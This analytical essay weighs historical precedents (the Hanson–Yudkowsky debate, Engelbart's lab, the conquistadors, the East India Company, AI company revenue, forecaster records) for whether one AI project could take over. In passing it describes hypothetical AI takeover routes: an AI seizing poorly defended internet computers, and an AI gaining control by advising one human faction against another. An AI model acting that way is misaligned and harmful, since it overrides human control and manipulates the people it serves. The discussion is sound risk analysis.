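The historical project counts only jumps of at least ten years, a standard that suits slow technologies. A jump of seven months is about 6% of that. A fourfold improvement, or two doublings, would be a jump of a hundred years in a technology that doubles every fifty years, but only eight months in one that doubles every four months. At the faster pace, an AI system would have to be about a billion times better than its predecessor to be ten years ahead, so the lack of a ten-year jump in AI is very little reassurance.

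Jumps are also harder to measure when a trend is young, because its past rate isn't settled. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. An eightfold improvement would be a jump of two years at the old rate but only one year at the new rate. Forecasters will keep finding jumps if they use the older rate, but may find none if they quickly adopt the latest one. Epoch AI's trend had about fifteen months of data when Mythos Preview appeared, so a few more months of results could noticeably change its slope.

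The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example of the problem. When it launched in March, people could solve all its interactive environments, while leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can account for a large part of its score.

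Steady improvement could produce such a rise, even though it looks like an enormous jump. Suppose a model starts at 1% and its odds of solving a task multiply by 2.1 every month. It scores about 2% after one month and 79% after eight. A straight line through the first two scores would take six years to reach 79%, so someone relying on it would conclude that the model was more than five years early, even though its odds grew at the same rate throughout. The history is too short to tell from the scores alone whether the ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect a jump or a fast, steady trend.

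Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend may not matter much to people who have to respond to it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin noted that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the AI model Mythos Preview could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days, while the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks.

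For fast technologies, it is more useful to compare a jump with the time other people need to catch up or defend themselves. IAPS reports an estimate that Chinese AI models are seven months behind American ones. A seven-month jump by the American models would double that lead.

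## Whether one company or small group has ever outgrown the rest

One group can come to dominate the world only if its lead over rivals keeps growing. Fast growth of the whole economy does not make this more likely, because a firm that merely keeps pace keeps the same share. A firm that produces a thousandth of world output would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else to match their combined output. That would take a little over six years if the firm tripled each year relative to the others, or 26 years if it gained 30% a year on them.

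No company has come close to outgrowing the rest of the world. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, and the largest firms have revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, less than 1% of that. Even this exaggerates their share, because revenue includes money that firms pass on to their suppliers. But the lack of takeovers is weak evidence against a future one if no firm ever had the means to attempt it. Groups that seemed to have the means and small forces that did conquer a whole region are more informative cases.

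### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a loop, with A aiding B, B aiding C and C aiding A. UberTool has found a set of tools whose loops are short and strong, and it plans to spend millions of dollars running these loops. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own developers. It will keep improving its tools in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

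Hanson asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering UberTool's plan. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so he asked what would convince them that the company had that chance. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to do something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set the standard too low. He would also distrust founders who talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in such a plan would not behave that way.

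The closest real case Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to create rapidly improving computer tools, which his team would use to build still better ones. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, at an event later nicknamed the "Mother of All Demos". The audience saw the first computer mouse shown in public, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text the web now runs on.

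Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Other people developed its ideas, and it never displaced anyone.

Hanson thought conditions had been close to ideal. Engelbart started soon after computers arrived, and Hanson considered the computer the most powerful invention of the century. Computer tools are unusually useful for improving one another, since programmers use software to write software. Engelbart also knew in detail what the tools would look like long before most of his profession did, and he had a skilled team and years to work. He never suggested that the team might take over the world, but if a head start on better tools can make a small group unstoppable, his team should at least have become far more productive than its rivals. According to Hanson, it did not become radically productive even at improving its own tools.

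Hanson doubted that Engelbart had been missing a few key ideas. He thought that even a trip through time to see a modern demonstration would not have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If so, UberTool's secrecy would be a disadvantage, because hiding its tools would cut it off from most of the people who could improve them.

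### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky blamed the failure on a lack of what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it has to work with. He titled a later post in the debate "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A mouse lets a programmer edit faster but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Like the steam engines that helped mine their own fuel, such tools do improve themselves, but each gain leads to a smaller one, so the process soon fades. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer, so each gain might lead to another at least as large.

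His counterexample was the rise of humans. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two cases in which something had taken over the world, by which he did not mean farming or industry. He believed that recursivity and the tendency of one success to make the next easier explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that Engelbart's tools had done little to improve the minds of the people who built them. Yudkowsky's theory therefore gave no reason to expect the laboratory to take off, so its failure is very weak evidence against him. It is strong evidence only against the simpler theory that a talented team with mutually improving tools is enough. The laboratory is also weak as a crucial case because its money ran out after about a decade. Hanson's challenge still has some force. People who reject UberTool but fear a small AI project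 need to say what the AI project has that UberTool lacks, and "recursivity" only names the difference until someone measures it.

The human precedent also fits local takeover less well than it first appears. No single tribe kept the benefits of intelligence to itself, because people copied one another's inventions. Chimpanzees could not copy them, so the gap opened between species instead of between human groups. Human evolution is therefore a better precedent for AI systems in general outgrowing people than for one laboratory outgrowing the others. Hanson also doubts that one breakthrough set humans apart. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that, according to the research, language and culture came from several modest improvements in the brain. He says evidence of an important difference in brain design between humans and other primates would influence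 him.

### What decides how far a winner pulls ahead

Hanson then asked a more general question. When several firms compete to make the next lawn mower or cell phone, how much better will the best one be than the rest? He listed fifteen factors, including these:

| Condition | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Past wins make the next win easier | Widens it |
| The first to seize a valuable resource can keep it cheaply | Widens it |
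| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| The law prevents rivals from sharing inputs or standards | Widens it |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Narrows it |
| Rivals can find out what the leader is doing | Narrows it |
| Products share standards and design features | Narrows it |
| Society stops anyone from winning too much | Narrows it |

The leader's margin over its closest rival tends to shrink as the number of competitors grows. If the quality of each firm's product varies at random along a bell curve, the better of two firms leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The best of ten leads the second best by only 0.54, although it is further above the average firm.

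Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more. One was that competitors with shared values are more likely to share information, so Engelbart was more likely to give the mouse to fellow scientists than an AI project would be to help another with different goals. He also pointed out that several people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

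Hanson gave the most attention to whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it depends on a few big advances. A team could get far ahead of everyone else by finding the one big idea behind machine intelligence, but not by finding one of ten thousand small ideas. As evidence against lumpiness, he told AI Impacts that the most cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that this share hardly differs between fields. Similarly, the biggest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 made up a small part of the total gain. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

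This is reasonable evidence about typical innovations but weaker evidence about rare, extreme ones, and a takeover would need only one of those. Citations also measure how much other academics used an idea, not how much power it gave its inventor.

### Why no city has taken off

Cities also improve themselves, since the people a good city attracts make it more attractive to others. Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* uses cities to mock the idea of a sudden takeover. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, not counting buildings. Most of that value comes from how the city is organized, because people pay to be near others they want to deal with. Yet planners settled much of the layout in the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands in any depth why it works.

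Hanson described a hypothetical in which some geniuses discover a mathematical theory of cities. They use it to design a far better city, where every improvement makes the others more valuable. Everyone moves there and pays trillions of dollars to do so. The designers spend the money on better theories and finally on a war machine to enslave everyone else.

Nobody worries that one new city will outgrow all the others, and Hanson thinks the reason applies to minds as well. A city works because people have gotten a great many details right, and no single insight can replace them. Building from scratch saves the cost of altering what is already there, but it only helps if the designers know which changes are good. Developers have raised the money for entirely new cities, such as New Songdo in South Korea, but Hanson thinks they don't know how to make one dramatically better.

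The comparison with cities is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to need only a single elegant theory of intelligence. It is weaker as an argument that AI must improve slowly. A planner can test perhaps one new city in a career and then waits decades for the results, while an AI company can train and compare many versions of a model in a year. Developers can also copy a successful model onto thousands of machines, which is impossible with a city. Getting thousands of details right may therefore take centuries for cities but months for AI. Quick copying also helps rivals if they can get the design.

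### Three conquests by small forces

Engelbart's team and the cities are cases where no takeover happened. The main precedents for a takeover come from the early 16th century. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wanted to correct what he saw as a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a group needs more power than everyone else combined to take over. Under that model, the group must either start as something like the United States or grow much faster than the rest of the world.

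Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, roughly a thousandth of the forces of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and the city fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 soldiers. To control trade in the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around it, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

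Kokotajlo thought technology was only part of the explanation. The Portuguese were hardly ahead of their opponents in Asia technologically, and the Aztecs and Incas killed men in steel armor. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and sailed home. He thought the invaders had also been better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice, whereas the Inca emperor had never faced people who made a habit of overseas conquest. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century attacking ports and building forts along the African coast.

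Other writers, including the historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond, have stressed disease. The invaders brought smallpox, measles and other infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that disease gave the Portuguese no such help in Asia. He also argued that an epidemic that killed 90% of a population would reduce its power about tenfold, which would still leave Cortés at a huge disadvantage. One critic answered that a society with such losses also loses its chain of command, so its power might fall a thousandfold. Neither calculation fits Mexico well, because smallpox arrived during the war and most of the deaths came after Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but later withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests.

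The objection about local allies is harder to answer. By the last stage of the war in Mexico, about 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native soldiers, many of them from peoples who hated Aztec rule. On this view, 500 Spaniards joined one side of a large war and ended up in charge of it. This makes the conquest less astonishing as a military feat, but it supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, because a small group needs little power of its own if it can direct other people's. He suggested that an AI could likewise gain control by advising one human faction against another. But the evidence for the Spaniards' cunning comes partly from their own accounts, and Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that they recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they defeated.

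The three conquests are also a biased sample, since they are famous because they succeeded. Kokotajlo answers that three such victories by people from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be luck, and that the Spaniards did not fail many times for each success. But at least one Spanish expedition did fail when Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. To estimate how often a small force wins, a historian would have to list all such expeditions before looking at how they ended.

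Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with far better weapons but kept its independence and industrialized within a few decades. Its rulers, unlike those of the Aztecs and Incas, had time to learn from what had happened elsewhere. People might be as unprepared as the Incas were if an AI attacked in an entirely new way, but they would be in a position more like Japan's if several smaller incidents had come first.

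### The East India Company

The East India Company is the nearest precedent for a business taking over by force. Investors founded it in London in 1600, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trader. It sent Robert Clive to Bengal, one of the richest regions of India, with instructions to keep out of local politics. Instead, Clive conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengal ruler's army, who changed sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The victory brought the company £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for further conquests, and it came to rule much of India.

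The East India Company's tax revenue is a clear example of one win making the next easier. But the company was never independent of the state that had chartered it. Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Cortés also lost power to his own king, who sent a viceroy to govern Mexico. In both cases a small group overwhelmed a distant society, and a larger power at home then took control of the territory.

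These conquests show that a group can dominate a region without first outgrowing it, so slow economic growth does not rule out a takeover. They are much weaker evidence that one group could take over everywhere, because none of the conquerors in these cases also defeated the strong states in their home region.

### Checking a company's forecast against past growth

A takeover by economic growth would show up in company accounts, where base rates are easier to find. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin popularized using these base rates to check forecasts of a company's sales. An analyst finds past companies that started at about the same size and counts how many grew as fast as the forecast requires over the same number of years. Starting size matters because large companies seldom grow as quickly as small ones.

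In 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion that year and projected that it would multiply by 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, reaching roughly $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared this with American companies of the past fifty years. Seven had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took ten. Their revenue typically grew by about 30% a year, while OpenAI planned to almost double its revenue every year for three years. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years.

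Epoch AI also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year, starting from above $10 billion, and found three. Nvidia did so twice, as demand for AI chips took off. The drugmaker Gilead did it with a new treatment for hepatitis C, and the gas exporter Cheniere did it when gas prices jumped, but revenue at both then leveled off and fell. Epoch AI concluded that, judging by past cases alone, OpenAI would "probably not" meet its target.

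The comparison, if anything, favored OpenAI, because all seven companies had reached $100 billion and it left out every company that got to $10 billion and stalled. But OpenAI was growing about threefold a year at the time, faster than Google had been at the same size. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, the record time for a company to go from nothing to $100 billion was also falling by about 40% a decade.

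According to an earlier report, OpenAI projected $129 billion in revenue for 2029. The technology writer John Battelle (2025) called that "fantasy" because revenue would have to double every year for five years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2026

OpenAI then stayed on schedule, and Anthropic grew much faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public.

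| Revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | About $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $6.8 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Latest annualized rate | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

An annualized rate is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace. The two columns are not strictly comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own cut as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price.

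Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Its annualized revenue went from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion ten months later, and no company of that size on Epoch AI's lists had grown at a similar rate. Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI judged in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

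OpenAI's target for 2028 now looks much less extreme. To take in $100 billion that year, it needs annualized revenue of about $100 billion by the middle of 2028, or growth of roughly 55% a year from the end of November. ByteDance kept up a similar pace for five years. The projection that Battelle called fantasy would require growth of about 45% a year.

Growth has slowed, however. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Its annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and if growth continued at the pace of the following three months, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's projections for the quarter. Insiders blamed customers who had not increased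 their spending (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

You and Bye had already raised the possibility that 2026 was a temporary spurt. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after the release of ChatGPT, then only threefold the next year. AI systems that write software on their own may have caused a second surge around the end of 2025, when they became reliable enough to be worth paying for. A third surge would depend on what else AI becomes good enough to do.

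### Why record growth is still far from a takeover

Past companies were a poor reference class for the revenue of the leading AI companies. This should make people less confident in applying other business precedents to AI, and it is strong evidence that customers find the products useful. It is only slight evidence for a local takeover, mainly because the two companies are still small compared with the world economy. At their latest annualized rates, they together take in about $131 billion a year, or 0.12% of world output. For a takeover, Anthropic alone would have to double its revenue over ten more times relative to everyone else.

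According to You and Bye, if the revenue of the leading AI companies kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast. Even if it came true, several competing companies might share the revenue, in which case there would be explosive growth without a local takeover.

Hanson's factors mostly point toward sharing. OpenAI went from far ahead of Anthropic at the start of 2025 to well behind it by late 2026. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also depends heavily on its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $567 million, which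 the company attributed mainly to computing power bought at short notice. Much of what customers pay therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centers.

Investors have also given a rough answer to Hanson's question about UberTool. Landymore reports that Anthropic's November share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A 1% chance of owning just one year of world output would be worth $1.1 trillion. Since ordinary profits must justify most of the price, investors seem to put the chance of Anthropic taking over the world economy well below 1%, or doubt that shareholders would collect the gains.

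UberTool would not have shown up in figures like these, though, because it planned to sell almost nothing until it was ready to dominate. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, earn their money by letting other firms use their best-selling tools. A company that began to follow UberTool's plan might report slower growth, because it would be keeping its best systems and more of its computing power for its own research. Outsiders would learn more from how far the company's internal models were ahead of those it sold, how much the internal models sped up its work, and whether rivals were still catching up.

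## How forecasts based on precedents have turned out

Anyone who judged OpenAI's revenue plan by the history of other large companies would have been too pessimistic. But that is only one forecast, and events that a good forecaster considers unlikely sometimes happen. Testing whether precedents give better forecasts than reasoning from causes requires many forecasts of each kind.

The forecasts need dates, because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. The forecasters must also have explained how they reached their answers, or nobody can tell which methods worked. And both sides should be able to agree on what happened. This last condition can easily fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented a long-running panel of AI experts, included a question that asked people to predict what the panel would later conclude, but it reported their answers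 as probabilities of the event itself. Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute revised the text.

Even with perfect records, a few surprises can determine which forecaster looks more accurate. Suppose one forecaster starts from base rates and gives each of twenty independent sharp breaks a 2% chance, while another reasons from mechanisms and gives each a 10% chance. If none happens, the likelihood ratio favors the first forecaster by 5.5 to 1. If one happens, the ratio is about even, and if two happen, it favors the second forecaster by 5.4 to 1.

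### Scoring the 2008 debate

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky comes closest to a direct contest between the two methods. In 2023 a reviewer searched the collected posts and essays, about 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013, for side predictions that could be checked against later events. Few of the predictions had dates or probabilities, so the reviewer asked whose view would have left someone who believed it more surprised by what happened.

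| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, computer copies of human brains or programmed AI? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
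| Does AI need enormous computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Largely not | Unclear |

Yudkowsky argued that Cyc's entries were only words. He said a chess program would play just as well if someone replaced every English name in it with a random symbol, but the same change to Cyc would show that it knew almost nothing about the world. Modern AI systems do not use Cyc's database.

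His worst error was about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that researchers used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase, and most of the progress in AI depended on this growth. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

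The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but accepted that a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

Commenters disputed several of the verdicts. The reviewer had credited Hanson with foreseeing that AI systems would share knowledge. Developers routinely adapt one trained network for a new purpose, and they can sometimes merge two by averaging their internal numbers. One critic replied that companies mostly train each new system from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Another noted that averaging works only when the two networks share a starting point and much of their early training. On computing power, a commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Others thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson. They argued that his admiration for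 Cyc suggested he expected engineers to build each skill separately, and that he would not have predicted a general language model.

Two of these objections have merit. The verdict on sharing knowledge is much weaker than the one on sharing improvements, since a better network design clearly helps everyone who adopts it. And if people still disagree fifteen years later about how a prediction turned out, it was probably too vague to test any forecaster.

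The scoring gives some support to reasoning from precedents, because Hanson's successes came from that method. He expected AI designs to converge because cars and many other technologies had started in many forms and then settled on one. Yudkowsky partly based his view of computing power on a causal account of how human brains differ from those of chimpanzees. But Hanson's hopes for Cyc rested on a lesson its creator drew from a single earlier program, which falls well short of Hanson's own standard. The scoring also doesn't test the idea of local takeover, since neither man had said it would happen by 2023.

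### Two verdicts on older futurists

Predictions from the middle of the 20th century have had longer to come true. In 2022 Karnofsky published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, based on work he had commissioned from Arb Research, a small consultancy that scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Later that year, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu examined a longer list of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that most had been wrong nearly all the time.

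Karnofsky and Luu scored different people, and Luu was harder on vague predictions. Karnofsky asked whether forecasting decades ahead is hopeless, and a writer who gets a fair share of predictions right is enough to show that it isn't. Luu asked which methods work. In his account, people who knew a field in detail did well, while those who applied one big idea to everything, such as exponential progress, did badly.

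Luu's finding counts against grand patterns in history, but it is not a test of base rates, because few of these futurists used any.

### How superforecasters did on AI

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world affairs. Their training teaches them to start from a base rate and then adjust it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and about nearer events that might bear on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The two groups had given these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

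| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from the same advances in language models. Treated as a single surprise, they favor the specialists' forecasts by a factor of only 2 to 4. If they were independent, the combined factor would be about 65.

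The superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much of green technology, but the superforecasters were more cautious and so came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

The typical participant did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

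Superforecasters had already made the same error about AI in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began running in 2021. Scores on the MATH benchmark were in what he called "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", and the next round of forecasts was also too low. Two later accounts agree that both forecasters and experts expected too little progress, but disagree about which group did worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters were furthest off and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts' forecasts were even lower than the forecasters'.

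Experts' forecasts were still too low in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two. That makes the gain less impressive, but the experts had still expected a score of 33% to take about five years.

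Forecasts from an older survey were much more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 352 AI researchers' predictions of when AI would pass 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, the magazine judged the forecasts "just right" overall. It assessed them soon after ChatGPT's release, so the review doesn't cover the years in which forecasters fell furthest behind.

### Todd's scorecard

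The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of results. These are some of his comparisons:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
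| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The length of a software task is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The mathematics forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median answer was off by about 28 years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

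Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, underestimating progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and improves explosively. By the project's own estimate, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion. The scenario's overall record is the best so far for a forecast made by reasoning through causes step by step. But its early stages mostly continued existing trends, and the explosive improvement was not due until 2027.

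Company leaders look worse in a much smaller tally, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled forecasts had come true by September, and company leaders made three of the four that missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two tallies are compatible because the ledger counts a forecast as a miss if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how late the event was. A leader whose forecasts were always six months too early would miss every time on the ledger but still do well by Todd's measure.

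Todd's comparison is good evidence that most people expected too little progress, but weaker evidence about how reliable each group is. He chose the questions himself, and many of the results reflect the same faster progress since 2024. If that progress had stalled in 2025, the groups might have ranked in the opposite order.

### Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than expected, but it is still too small a share of the economy to show up in national growth.

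Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar split among 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine learning research. But they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

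Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast much earlier, writing in January 2001 that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil has since argued that official figures leave out most of the value of free digital services. By one estimate he cites, Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States in a year when its users' time on the site was worth $230 billion, even at the minimum wage. That may be a fair point about well-being, but it doesn't make his forecast of measured growth correct. He still expects human-level AI at roughly the date he gave in 2005, and that forecast looks much stronger than the one about growth.

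The slow spread of electricity and computers has so far been a better guide to economic growth than the speed of AI research has, though ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against explosive growth later.

Some bolder forecasts can soon be checked. Musk predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months, while an OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that growth would exceed 5% in 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% range. A quarter at 5% would not, so Roon could be right even if growth were still following its recent pattern.

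### Whether forecasters chose the wrong precedent

Defenders of the outside view can reply that superforecasters had a sound method but chose the wrong class of past events. Some evidence suggests that superforecasters have changed their minds about the class. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade", electricity is one of the century, and farming is one of the millennium. In mid-2025, the level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest was technology of the decade, but by spring 2026 it was technology of the century, chosen by 43% of them.

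It is reasonable to change the reference class in response to evidence, but doing so doesn't make the earlier forecasts more accurate. If forecasters can always say afterward that another precedent was the right one, no result can count against the method. The defense would be stronger if superforecasters had said in 2022 which results would make them switch to a different precedent.

They could also have extended AI's own recent trend, which many forecasters count as an outside view. In the 2022 tournament, the rule that mechanically extended the trend beat the typical participant. Epoch AI thought that forecasters had underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill partly because they didn't extend the existing trend. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended low test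 scores in a straight line, which underestimates later gains.

But extending a trend line still requires judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecast relies mainly on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to reach that point from three years of work to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

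A rough calculation shows how much these two choices matter. If the task length was three hours in April 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, the length must double about 9.4 times to reach one year of work, or 11 times to reach three. This takes 60 months under the older assumptions, ending in spring 2031, and 38 months under the newer ones, ending in mid-2029. The date is earlier if each doubling takes less time than the last. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will get faster in this way, and that there may be no right task length to target. They have since added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

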